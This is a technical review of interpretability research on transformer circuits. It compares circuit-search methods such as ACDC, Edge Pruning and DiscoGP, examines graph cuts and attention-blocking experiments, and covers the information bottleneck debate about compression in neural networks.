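Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, ran ACDC on GPT-2 medium with prompts that call for stored knowledge, such as "The official language of France is". They looked for a separate circuit for each of 14 relations, such as the one between a country and its language. They scored each circuit by Hit@10, the share of prompts for which the right answer is among the ten most likely tokens.

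*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* applied ACDC to a copying task in five Pythia models. The prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again. The model has to produce the sixth word next.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, returned to IOI in GPT-2 small and compared several circuit search methods. Their main method was DiscoGP, which learns masks as Edge Pruning does but sets cut edges to zero. It also favors circuits whose removal reduces the model to chance performance. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, applied DiscoGP to two speech encoders, HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, and masked individual weights as well as edges.

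| Model and task | Search and source | Edges in graph | Edges kept | Behaviour kept | Value on cut edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | ACDC, in Bhaskar and colleagues | about 32,500 | about 1,100 (3.4%) | KL 0.92 | corrupted prompt |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | Edge Pruning, same source | about 32,500 | about 1,100 (3.4%) | KL 0.25 | corrupted prompt |
| CodeLlama-13B, Boolean expressions, instruction | Edge Pruning, same source | 3,872,820 | 1,041 (0.03%) | 79.3% accuracy (full model 82.0%) | corrupted prompt |
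| CodeLlama-13B, Boolean expressions, examples | Edge Pruning, same source | 3,872,820 | 1,464 (0.04%) | 87.3% accuracy (full model 89.3%) | corrupted prompt |
| Pythia-70m, copying | ACDC, in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | 1,324 | about 440 (32.9%) | KL 0.24 | corrupted prompt |
| Pythia-1.4b, copying | ACDC, same source | 80,581 | about 2,100 (2.6%) | KL 0.50 | corrupted prompt |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | ACDC, in Chen and colleagues | 32,491 | 353 (1.1%) | 90.8% accuracy | corrupted prompt |
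| GPT-2 small, IOI | ACDC, same source | 32,491 | 2,195 (6.8%) | 87.5% accuracy | zero |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | DiscoGP, same source | 32,491 | 1,158 (3.6%) | 100% accuracy | zero |
| GPT-2 medium, stored knowledge | ACDC, in Yao and colleagues | 231,877 | 92–573 (0.04–0.25%) | mean Hit@10 0.73 (full model 0.98) | zero |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, naming vowels | DiscoGP, in Wei and colleagues | not given | 0.6%, with 3.1% of weights | 85.6% accuracy (full encoder 55.3%) | zero |

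The total for GPT-2 medium comes from the same counting method that gives 32,491 connections for GPT-2 small. Yao and colleagues say only that they kept less than 10%.

Large models look far more concentrated when circuit size is given as a percentage of edges rather than a count. From Pythia-70m to Pythia-1.4b, the circuit's share of edges falls from 32.9% to 2.6%, but the number of edges in it rises from about 440 to about 2,100 because the full graph is 61 times larger. Pythia-1b has more parameters than Pythia-410m but fewer layers and heads, so its graph has only 10,009 edges, and its circuit takes up 9.4% of them, compared with 4.3% for Pythia-410m. CodeLlama's circuit contains 0.03% of its edges, but that is more than the roughly 390 edges that Edge Pruning needed for IOI in a graph about 120 times smaller.

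The number of edges needed also depends on how much error a researcher accepts. In the Pythia models, moving to the next threshold up or down changed the circuit's size by a factor of two to three, so an edge count means little without a faithfulness score.

The search method also affects how many connections appear to be enough. On the copying task, in the Pythia models above 160 million parameters, ACDC circuits recovered 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered only 2–15%. EAP-IG ranks each edge separately, so its top edges may not form a path from the input to the output. A version of EAP-IG still has the best average score on the MIB benchmark, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

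Yao and colleagues tested random connected circuits of the same size as the ones they had found. The random circuits did much worse, with a Hit@10 of 0.00 for all 14 relations. This shows that not just any few hundred edges would work for these relations, but it's a weak test because zeroing more than 99% of a model's edges at random will almost always destroy its output. A circuit can easily beat random sets and still differ from what the model normally uses.

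### Where a few edges are not enough

The clearest failures are in knowledge recall. Yao and colleagues found a circuit of 433 edges for recalling the colour of the inside of a fruit, but Hit@10 fell from 1.00 in the full model to 0.20 in the circuit, even on the facts they had used to find it. For recalling a person's native language, a circuit with only 92 edges scored 0.76.

Some circuits did better than the whole model. On new facts about countries and their languages, GPT-2 medium had a Hit@10 of 0.16, while the 329-edge circuit had 0.75. Yao and colleagues suggest that noise from other components may hold the full model back. They may be right, but a circuit that succeeds where the model fails doesn't describe the model accurately. The circuits and the model differed widely on individual relations, but averaging over all 14 hides these errors, with Hit@10 on new facts at 0.47 for the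 circuits and 0.44 for the model.

Edge counts also don't measure how much of each node the model uses. An edge into an MLP block counts as one edge whether a fact depends on one of the block's neurons or on thousands. A fact could therefore be spread widely through the weights and still have a small circuit.

Faithful circuits are harder to find for broad tasks than for narrow ones. With a single IOI template, ACDC and EAP produced circuits about as faithful as Edge Pruning's unless the circuits were very small. With 30 templates, Edge Pruning's circuits were much more faithful. Circuits for copying rare words were also consistently larger than those for copying common words.

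Chen and colleagues also ran Edge Pruning on a second task, completing the documentation of a Python function. It kept about 3,400 edges, or 10% of the graph, compared with about 500 for IOI, and accuracy was only 88%. DiscoGP found circuits of about 1,100 edges for the same task with over 99% accuracy, but it only required them to give the right answer. Edge Pruning also required its circuits to match the rest of the model's output. Task difficulty alone therefore doesn't determine the size of a circuit.

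Removing more edges eventually breaks circuits that work at larger sizes. For predicting "he" or "she" after a name, Edge Pruning's circuit with 0.21% of the edges (about 68) was 55% accurate and agreed with the full model on 64% of prompts. With a similar number of edges, a circuit for picking a later year could still do part of the task, giving the correct years 0.44 more total probability than the incorrect ones.

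The same pattern appears in models small enough to check almost by hand. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ random Markov chains (processes in which the next state depends only on the current one). With one attention block and one MLP block per layer, the graph has only 23 edges. They replaced the value on each edge with its average over a batch of sequences, kept the edges that mattered most, and then tested adding or removing edges.

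The models learned one of four strategies for predicting the next state, depending on $K$ and the length of training. Two strategies estimate probabilities from the sequence itself, using either how often each state has appeared or which states have followed which. The other two use the same statistics to identify which training chain produced the sequence, then retrieve that chain's probabilities from the weights. Each strategy has its own sparse circuit. In the simplest circuit, the first attention block averages over the states so far, and the first MLP block turns the average into a prediction.

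The sparse circuit reproduced the predictions reasonably well for models that had memorised 32 chains, but not for those that had memorised 64 or 128, and adding edges helped only slightly. This suggests that recall uses more of the graph when there is more to remember, even if the overall strategy stays the same. However, this graph has only 23 edges, so a "sparse" circuit here is a much larger share of the edges than the 0.03% in CodeLlama.

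Some studies make their circuits look smaller than they are by testing more edges than they report. A common test keeps every outgoing edge of any node that has at least one edge in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that accuracy on this test was up to 85 percentage points higher than when only the selected edges were kept. Such scores are evidence about nodes, and can't show that a few edges are enough.

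### What the cut edges still supply

A circuit could be small because the model computes the task in only a few places. It could also be small because the edges outside it still carry everything that the clean and corrupted prompts have in common, or because the search found one of many small sets of edges that are each sufficient.

Replacing the corrupted-prompt values on the cut edges with zeros tests how much the corrupted prompt supplies. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI with both kinds of value, using the same threshold. The circuits averaged 353 edges with corrupted-prompt values and 2,195 with zeros. Some of the additional edges probably carry information that both prompts share, such as the fact that a name should come next. Others may only keep the inputs to later nodes within their usual range, which zeros can disrupt.

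But the corrupted prompt can't be the whole explanation. DiscoGP also uses zeros, and across 20 runs it averaged fewer than 1,000 edges with over 99% accuracy. A better search therefore removed more than half of the additional edges.

The scoring can also leave out shared information, since IOI accuracy compares only the two names. Chen and colleagues changed Edge Pruning's objective from matching the full model's output to getting the task right, so the circuit no longer had to reproduce the rest of the model's prediction. The average circuit shrank from 499 edges to 320.

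For CodeLlama, the original and corrupted prompts both contain a Boolean expression in the same format, and the cut edges carry values from the corrupted prompt. Those values can already convey that the answer should be "True" or "False", so the 1,041 remaining edges only have to convey which of the two it is. Repeating the search with the cut edges set to zero would show how much the other 3.87 million edges contribute. If the whole output were scored, the circuit could no longer pass just by ranking the two answers correctly.

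### One circuit or many

The strongest evidence that circuits aren't unique comes from networks small enough for researchers to test every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this for small MLPs trained on logical functions such as XOR. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, many different circuits computed XOR without error. Individual circuits also had several valid interpretations as sequences of logical steps. Because the test was exhaustive, a poor search algorithm can't explain these results. However, the networks have no attention, and their edges connect individual neurons.

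Chen and colleagues used DiscoGP to find a circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both reach 100% accuracy. They share 96 edges, about twice the 46 or so expected for two random sets of these sizes, though the paper describes the overlap as close to chance.

They also conclude that several mechanisms are active in the model at once. Their own removal test counts against a simple version of this, in which the two circuits are independent copies. Cutting the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's edges in place, along with the rest of the model, so an independent second circuit should have kept the model working. Instead, accuracy falls to 46%, about the level of guessing. Either both circuits need some of the 96 edges they share, or the remaining edges outside the second circuit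 interfere with it.

Further runs support the idea of a shared core. Twenty circuits found with the overlap penalty used 7,382 different edges in total, and 11 edges appeared in all 20. Twenty random sets of about 930 edges would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, though Chen and colleagues emphasise how few edges the circuits shared. The 11 edges alone gave an accuracy of over 90%.

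Chen and colleagues then reduced these 11 edges to three, which form a chain from the embedding to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. With every other edge set to zero, the model still chose the right name in 86.7% of sentences.

A kind of counting could explain how three edges do what seemed to need 26 heads. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers in the original IOI circuit. With no input to its queries and keys, it attends equally to every position. If it lowers the score of each name it reads, it lowers "John" twice and "Mary" once, which puts "Mary" ahead. The ordinary name movers don't work this way, so the three edges would be sufficient without being how the model usually gets its answer.

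Cutting any one of these edges in the full model leaves accuracy above 99%, but cutting any two lowers it to about 31%. This is puzzling because one cut already stops any signal that needs the whole chain. The second cut must lower accuracy in some other way.

Chen and colleagues also tried to find circuits that avoid all three edges. They couldn't get above 80% accuracy on IOI as a whole, and succeeded only when they split the sentences by whether the indirect object comes first or second. They take this success as evidence that the three edges aren't essential. But the split makes the task much easier, so the alternatives may be circuits for that easier task. When the indirect object always comes first, as in the sentence about Mary and John, a circuit can get every answer right by picking the first name, without detecting which name is repeated.

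Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for why there are so many circuits. Suppose each edge adds a small amount to the final answer. There are more than $10^{1900}$ ways to choose 1,000 edges from 32,491, so many different choices must add up to nearly the same total. If the right answer is ahead by a comfortable margin, all of these choices give the same answer. The argument assumes that contributions add up approximately, and it shows only that such sets exist, not that the model relies on any particular one.

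Much of the apparent freedom in choosing a circuit comes from requiring it to reproduce so little of the model's output, and a stricter test leaves fewer alternatives. When Chen and colleagues optimised Edge Pruning for the right answer, the two least similar IOI circuits shared only 6.4% of the edges that appeared in either. When they made the circuits match the model's whole output, the lowest overlap was 34%. Bhaskar and colleagues, who also matched the whole output, found overlaps mostly between 50% and 70% over 12 random starting points. Random circuits of the size they used for IOI would overlap by about 1%.

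Different edges can also carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* searched for separate circuits for copying rare and common words. Edges that belonged to only one circuit also helped copy words of other frequencies, even though the circuits looked specialised. The edges shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of a circuit's performance in every model above 70 million parameters. To check its tests, the study also trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. The same tests detected two different computations in these models, so they probably would have detected separate mechanisms for rare and common words if the difference had been large.

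### Finding a circuit or building one

Learning a mask is a form of training, so it could create an ability that the model did not have. Wei and colleagues' results show that this risk is real. On a task of telling 15 vowels apart, Wav2Vec 2.0 with a trained output layer scored 55.3%. With only the 0.6% of edges and 3.1% of weights that DiscoGP selected, it scored 85.6%. But when the researchers applied the same search to an untrained encoder with random weights, it scored 74.3%.

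Wei and colleagues take the gap between 74.3% accuracy without pretraining and 85.6% with it as evidence that pretraining contributes useful circuits, which seems right. But choosing what to keep in a random encoder was enough to get most of that accuracy, and for detecting fake speech, the random encoder did as well as the pretrained one, at about 89%. These numbers don't carry over directly to IOI, because a search that masks only edges has much less freedom than one that also masks weights. They are still a reason to use an untrained network as a control for any method that learns masks, alongside random edge sets.

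Another check is to cut each of the circuit's edges separately in the circuit and in the full model, and compare the effects. If the search built something new, edges could be essential to the circuit but irrelevant to the model. Bhaskar and colleagues made this comparison for four GPT-2 circuits. Every edge that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, and the two effects were almost proportional. Some edges had a small effect in the circuit and none in the model, perhaps because the full model had backups that the circuit lacked. This is good evidence that Edge Pruning mostly finds connections the model already uses, at least in circuits with several hundred edges or more. The three-edge IOI circuit does much worse on this comparison. Its edges form a single chain, so cutting any one of them breaks the circuit, but cutting the same edge in the full model barely changes the model's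 accuracy.

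## Places that all the signal must pass through

Three edges may be enough to produce the right answer in IOI, but the full model hardly depends on any one of them, because the signal can reach the output by other routes. To be sure of stopping a signal, we have to close every route from where the information enters to the output. A set of edges whose removal closes every route is called a cut, and a bottleneck, in the graph sense, is a small cut.

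A cut limits how much the output can depend on the information. Let $X$ be some fact about the prompt, $Z$ everything that crosses the cut, and $Y$ the output. If $Y$ depends on $X$ only through $Z$, then

$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z) \le H(Z).$$

The inequality on the left is the data processing inequality, which holds because later layers can't recover information about $X$ that $Z$ lacks. The one on the right holds because $Z$ can't carry more information than its own entropy, which is at most the capacity of the cut. If a cut can carry ten bits, the output can't contain more than ten bits about $X$, however much computation follows.

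### Between layers

In GPT-2 small's graph of 32,491 edges, the smallest cut between the embedding and the output has 157 edges. The embedding has an edge to each of the 156 heads and MLP blocks, and each of those has an edge to the output. Together with the direct edge from the embedding to the output, these form 157 routes that share no edges. A cut must remove at least one edge from each route, and removing the 157 edges into the output is enough.

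This is a simple case of the max-flow min-cut theorem, which states that the maximum flow between two nodes in a network equals the lowest total capacity of any set of edges that separates them. *I-CARE* (2026), a study of unlearning in image generators, uses the theorem to find this lowest-capacity set.

Cuts between the middle layers are far larger. Halfway up GPT-2 small, 79 nodes have written to the residual stream and 223 inputs have yet to read from it, so 17,617 edges cross the midpoint, or 54% of the total. But the cut is much narrower when measured by the numbers the model stores, because at any one token position those edges all pass through a single vector of 768 numbers, which can hold 12,288 bits at 16 bits per number.

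### Between positions

Only attention heads carry information between token positions, which limits the routes it can take. In IOI, the clean prompt about Mary and John and the corrupted one with "Sally" differ only at the second "John", so any information that changes the answer must leave that position through attention. Four later positions can read it: "gave", "a", "drink" and the final "to". GPT-2 small has 144 heads at each position, but last-layer heads at the first three positions can't affect the answer, because no later head reads their output. That leaves $144 + 3 \times 132 = 540$ combinations of a head and a reading position, and blocking all of them makes a complete cut.

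The 144 heads at the final position form another cut, since all information from earlier tokens reaches that position through them. Together they can carry up to 147,456 bits, and the task requires one bit. The four S-inhibition heads belong to both cuts, but the architecture doesn't force the signal through those four, so if the signal is concentrated there, that is a result of training.

The cut also depends on how the corrupted prompt differs from the original. If the corrupted prompt swapped the first two names instead, the information would enter at those two tokens, and the final position could read it directly from them.

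Measuring the information that crosses a cut can be misleading here, because the rest of the sentence reaches the output by other routes. Suppose a data set uses only the names Mary and John, in either order equally often, and $X$ is which of them the sentence repeats. The S-inhibition heads mostly pass on whether the repeated name came first or second. That bit alone carries no information about $X$, but the output does reveal $X$, because the name movers can also read the names in their original order. If $W$ is the part of the prompt that goes around the cut, and $W$ is independent of $X$, the correct bound is

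$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z \mid W) \le H(Z).$$

The capacity limit therefore still holds, but $I(X;Z)$ is no longer a limit. If $W$ isn't independent of $X$, even the capacity limit fails. For example, if every sentence about a store repeated the name John, the model could get the answer from "store".

### Attention weights are not capacities

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, treat attention weights as the capacities of pipes. Their nodes are the tokens' vectors at each layer, and an edge's capacity is the attention weight from one token to another, averaged over heads. Each token's vector also passes unchanged to the next layer, so they mix the attention matrix $W_{\text{att}}$ with the identity matrix $I$:

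$$A = 0.5\,W_{\text{att}} + 0.5\,I .$$

They then compute the maximum flow between a vector in an upper layer and each input token. If "to" attends to "gave" with capacity 0.4, and "gave" attends to "John" with capacity 0.3 in the layer below, that route can carry 0.3. Their alternative method, attention rollout, multiplies the two weights and gives 0.12.

To test this, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input word with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. At the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. They also compared the scores with gradients in a DistilBERT model trained to classify sentiment, but there the correlations were only 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14. They warn that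 the method makes many simplifying assumptions.

An attention weight only scales a vector, so it doesn't measure how much information the vector carries. A vector multiplied by 0.01 can still carry nearly all the same information, and a later node can amplify it. A vector with a large weight can also carry no information. Many models attend heavily to the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink. If that token is a fixed start marker, it has no earlier tokens to read, so its vector is identical on every prompt and carries zero bits. The model may still depend on it. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai et al., 2025) found that blocking attention to the start marker was "devastating" for arithmetic.

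Attention weights can also carry task information. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the name mover heads copy "Mary" because their queries select it. The flow is therefore assigned to the edge from "Mary", even though the information that determines which name to copy arrives through the query.

Flow networks also assume a conservation rule that information in a transformer doesn't follow. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) defines a flow network so that the total flow into each intermediate node equals the total flow out, but a transformer can copy a bit to a hundred later components without losing any of it. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) replaces the raw attention weights with other capacities, but it still solves a maximum-flow problem, so the same objection applies.

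### Blocking attention: the 2023 experiments

Blocking attention between two positions tests that route directly. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) does this by setting the attention score to minus infinity before the model converts scores into weights, which makes the weight zero. The other weights then grow so that they still sum to one, so a good experiment also blocks attention to an unimportant token as a control.

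They applied this method to factual recall, using prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the right answer is "Apple". They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly. They blocked the last position from reading the subject ("Beats Music") in nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL's 48, or five of GPT-J's 28. Doing this in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35–45%, and the drop was largest in earlier layers, so the last position seems to read the relation ("is owned by") before the subject.

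To see what the subject's last token held by then, Geva and colleagues converted its vector into a ranking of words and compared the top 50 with words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the upper layers, nearly half matched. For "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Much of the model's information about the subject therefore gathers at one token before it is used at the last position.

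But the 60% measures only a partial cut, because the last position could still read the subject in all the other layers and could read any token in between that had already picked up the information.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023, *Label Words are Anchors*) studied prompts that contain worked examples, such as a film review followed by "Sentiment: Positive", where "Positive" is the label word. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they blocked attention from the label words to all earlier text. This changed the models' answers considerably when done in the first five layers, but made little difference when done in the last five or to randomly chosen other words. They concluded that information from the examples gathers at the label words in early layers, and that the model retrieves it from there in later layers.

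Their follow-up experiment comes closer to a real cut. They removed the examples and kept only the saved vectors of the label words and of formatting words such as "Review:", so everything the model could learn from the examples had to come through those few positions. The table gives averages over four classification tasks.

| What the model keeps of the examples | GPT-2 XL: same label as with full examples | GPT-2 XL: accuracy | GPT-J: same label | GPT-J: accuracy |
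|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 51.9% | 100% | 56.8% |
| Vectors of label and formatting words | 79.5% | 45.0% | 89.1% | 55.6% |
| Vectors of formatting words and other words (best of 20 random sets) | 57.5% | 41.7% | 71.1% | 52.3% |
| Text of label and formatting words only | 51.1% | 38.8% | 53.5% | 40.8% |

The vectors do much better than the same words as plain text, so they must contain something from the examples. Label words alone weren't enough, perhaps because the model uses the formatting to work out what kind of answer to give. This cut contains few tokens, but each saved token in GPT-2 XL comes with a vector of 1,600 numbers for each of 48 layers, or 76,800 numbers in all.

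Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern at punctuation. They gave Pythia-2.8b short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, then asked how one of the two feels about an invitation. They fixed the attention weights and replaced value vectors with those from a story with the opposite preference, rather than blocking attention. Replacing the vectors across whole phrases such as "John loves parties," lowered the logit difference by 75%. Replacing them everywhere in the phrases except at the commas lowered it by 38%, and replacing them only at the commas lowered it by 37%.

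They then inserted irrelevant text into stories with a period after each preference. Replacing the periods had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the phrases with no extra text, and 1.15 times the effect with 22 extra tokens.

On real film reviews that the model had classified correctly, deleting the direction that represents sentiment from every token lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points, and deleting it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18. Tigges and colleagues call this a partial information bottleneck, which is fair because about half of the effect doesn't depend on the commas. In the story experiments, fixing the attention weights also kept the model from shifting its attention to other tokens when the information at a comma was altered. Those experiments therefore measure what the commas normally supply, not whether the model could do without them.

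### Tests on newer models

Later work suggests that models commonly gather information at particular tokens, but where and how they do so varies. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more to recall at the subject's last token than the MLP blocks do. Geva and colleagues had found that the MLP blocks contribute more in GPT-2 XL.

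The importance of punctuation varies even more between models. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, trained GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer questions like "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" At each layer, they set either the vectors at periods and question marks or all the other vectors to zero. Punctuation was necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's. Even the GPT-2 result may be partly trivial, because the question mark ends the example prompt. If the model gives its answer there, the upper layers will need little besides that token.

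Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced a two-stage route in Gemma 3 27B. The model sees a trivia question and its own answer, then rates its confidence from 0 to 9. Information about confidence gathers at the line break after the answer, then moves to the final colon. Blocking the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20% of ratings, with the peak in layers 22–28. Blocking the colon from attending to the line break changed about 21%, with the peak in layers 30–36. Blocking an unimportant token changed about 10%, so each block's effect was only about ten percentage points above the control.

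When a longer prompt put more than a hundred tokens between the line break and the colon, blocking the direct edge between them had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues think the information travelled through the tokens in between. If so, the information still gathers at the line break, but the direct edge to the colon is not a bottleneck.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) tests blocking such a detour along with the direct route. In a model that answers questions about images, a signal indicating where to look has to get from a word that names a shape to the colon before the answer. Blocking the colon from reading the shape word preserved 99.7% of answers, and blocking only the tokens in between from reading it preserved 90.6%, but blocking both preserved only 25.3%. Testing either route alone would have made the shape word look almost irrelevant.

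The narrowest bottleneck in these experiments was found in arithmetic. Mamidanna and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B sums of three numbers from 0 to 100 and restricted how information could move between tokens. For the first 15 of 32 layers, they replaced each token's vector with its average over prompts that had the same token in that position but different numbers elsewhere, so no token could carry information about another. In the next two layers, only the last token could attend to the others. After that, each token could attend only to itself and the start marker.

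With these restrictions, the model still solved 99.5% of the sums it had originally answered correctly. All the last token's information about the other numbers had therefore come through two layers of attention. Those layers have 64 heads, which can carry about 131,000 bits, while three numbers from 0 to 100 contain at most 20 bits. The result shows that two layers are enough, though the unrestricted model may use others. It also depends on the averaging, since simpler ways of blocking information between tokens in the early layers destroyed performance.

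The same two layers aren't enough for all arithmetic. On multiplication of two numbers, they preserved 71% of the correct answers in Llama-3-8B and only 50% in the later Llama-3.1-8B.

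## The information bottleneck principle applied to a network's internals

A narrow cut limits how much information reaches the output, but what gets through could still be irrelevant to the task. The information bottleneck (IB) principle addresses relevance by defining a good representation as one that keeps as little information about the input as possible while still predicting the target. Researchers first used it to describe what training does to whole networks, and later to search for circuits. Both uses require a measure of the information inside a network, and the obvious measure is useless without added noise.

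### Relevant and irrelevant bits

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, started from the problem of compressing a signal. A transcript of a speech contains far less information than a recording of it, but it preserves all the words. That makes it a good compression for someone who wants the words and a bad one for someone who wants to identify the speaker. Tishby and colleagues make this choice explicit by naming a second variable $Y$, such as the words, and counting only information about $Y$ as relevant. If $X$ is the input and $Z$ is its compressed representation, the aim is to minimise

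$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y).$$

The first term measures how much information $Z$ keeps about the input, and the second measures how much it keeps about the target. One bit about the target offsets $\beta$ bits about the input. At $\beta = 0$ the best representation is the same for every input, and it becomes more detailed as $\beta$ grows.

Suppose a set of IOI sentences varies in three independent ways, each evenly split: the sentence repeats the first name or the second, the people go to a store or a park, and one gives the other a drink or a book. Let $Y$ be whether the right answer is the first name or the second.

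| What $Z$ keeps | $I(X;Z)$ | $I(Z;Y)$ | Value to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3 bits | 1 bit | $3 - \beta$ |
| Which name the sentence repeats | 1 bit | 1 bit | $1 - \beta$ |
| Store or park | 1 bit | 0 bits | $1$ |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | $0$ |

Keeping only the repeated name is always better than keeping everything, and it's better than keeping nothing once $\beta$ is above 1. In general, the best representation gives an input $x$ the code $z$ with a probability proportional to

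$$p(z)\, \exp\bigl(-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(y \mid x) \,\|\, p(y \mid z)\bigr)\bigr),$$

so inputs that predict the same target get the same codes. Finding this solution requires the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$, which is easy to write down for eight sentences but not for all of English.

The representations in the second and third rows of the table each keep one bit, but only one of them is useful for the task. This is the difference between the IB principle and a bottleneck in a graph. Tishby and colleagues use "bottleneck" to mean a limited set of codes, not a location. A vector of 768 numbers can satisfy the principle perfectly if only the relevant bit varies. A one-bit edge that carries "store or park" violates it completely, because that bit is irrelevant to the task.

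### The dispute over compression

*Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, applied the principle to training. Its small network, with layers of 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units, learned to sort 4,096 inputs into two classes. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked $I(X;Z)$ and $I(Z;Y)$ for each layer during training. They reported that the layers first learned to predict the target and then, in a second phase, lost information about the input. They argued that this loss, or compression, helps a network do well on new inputs.

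Other researchers soon questioned whether compression happens in general. *Information Bottleneck* (2021), an analysis of networks with rounded values, recounts how Saxe and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with ReLU as the activation function instead of tanh. Tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, so all large inputs give nearly the same output, whereas ReLU sets negative numbers to zero but has no upper limit. They concluded that the compression came from tanh. The reply to their paper was that Saxe and colleagues didn't know how to estimate mutual information correctly.

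Whether a network compresses information depends partly on its activation function. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that ReLU networks sometimes compress and sometimes don't, depending on their random starting weights. The average over 50 starts had no distinct phases. Three other activation functions without an upper limit produced compression, though less than tanh.

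Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) showed in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that neither side had measured a change in mutual information. An ordinary network is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. If no two inputs give exactly the same vector $Z$ in a layer, that vector identifies the input, however small the differences are. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, $I(X;Z)$ is then 12 bits in every layer and at every stage of training. If the inputs vary continuously, it is infinite. Goldfeld and colleagues prove that, for tanh networks with almost any weights, $I(X;Z)$ is constant when the inputs are discrete and infinite when they are continuous.

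The earlier studies got changing values because they sorted each unit's output into bins before calculating the information. Suppose a unit gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 for four equally likely inputs. The outputs appear to carry one bit with bins 0.5 wide, and two bits with bins 0.05 wide. If training then moves the outputs to 0.11, 0.12, 0.86 and 0.87, they appear to carry only one bit even with the narrow bins, though all four are still different. Binned information therefore measures how tightly the outputs cluster at the scale of the bins.

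The same problem affects the information carried by an edge in a transformer. If a head's output differs only in the fourth decimal place depending on which name a sentence repeats, the edge still carries the full bit about that name.

### What noise changes

Goldfeld and colleagues solve the problem by adding a little random noise to the output of every hidden unit. Differences in output much smaller than the noise no longer identify the input, so the mutual information becomes finite and depends on the weights. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) emphasises that this noise is part of the network, which trains with the noisy values. A small amount made little difference in networks that classify handwritten digits. They averaged 50 errors without noise, 51 with a standard deviation of 0.1, 86 with 0.2 and 2,200 with 0.5.

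Their simplest example is a single tanh unit that has to separate the input 3 from the inputs −3, −1 and 1. At first its weight is zero, so all four inputs give the same output, which carries no information. As the weight grows, the outputs move apart. If the noise were too small to confuse any of them, they would carry two bits. Later, the outputs for −3, −1 and 1, which belong to the same class, all approach the lower limit of tanh and become indistinguishable. This compresses the input to 0.81 bits, the entropy of a three-to-one split.

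The original 2017 network behaved the same way once it had noise. In its fifth layer, the information rose until epoch 28 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), then fell from about epoch 80 as the outputs began to cluster. Compression can therefore be real, but it disappeared almost entirely when Goldfeld and colleagues added a constraint that kept the units away from their limits. Accuracy on new inputs was 98% with the constraint and 97% without it. In the network that compressed, the loss on new inputs began to rise around epoch 3,200, while two of its layers were compressing. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that compression and good generalisation may not be causally related. One pair of networks can't rule out a link, but it shows that a network can generalise well without compressing.

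The amount of noise also matters. With much more noise, the outputs still clustered, but the information hardly fell, because the noise had already blurred together the inputs that later merged. A figure for the bits of information in a hidden layer therefore means little without the noise level or the bin size.

### Compression in language models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, looked for the two phases in much larger models. They used saved checkpoints from the training of OLMo2, a family of open language models, and 10,000 samples of web text. Here $X$ is the current token, alone or with up to three tokens before it, and $Y$ is the same number of tokens after it. To estimate the information, they:

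1. Scale each vector in a layer to length one and compare its direction with 100 random reference directions.
2. Convert the 100 similarities into weights that sum to one, so that each vector belongs partly to several bins.
3. Average the weights over all vectors and calculate the entropy, which is high if the vectors point in many directions.
4. Subtract the average entropy among vectors that share the same $X$, or the same $Y$, and average the result over the layers.

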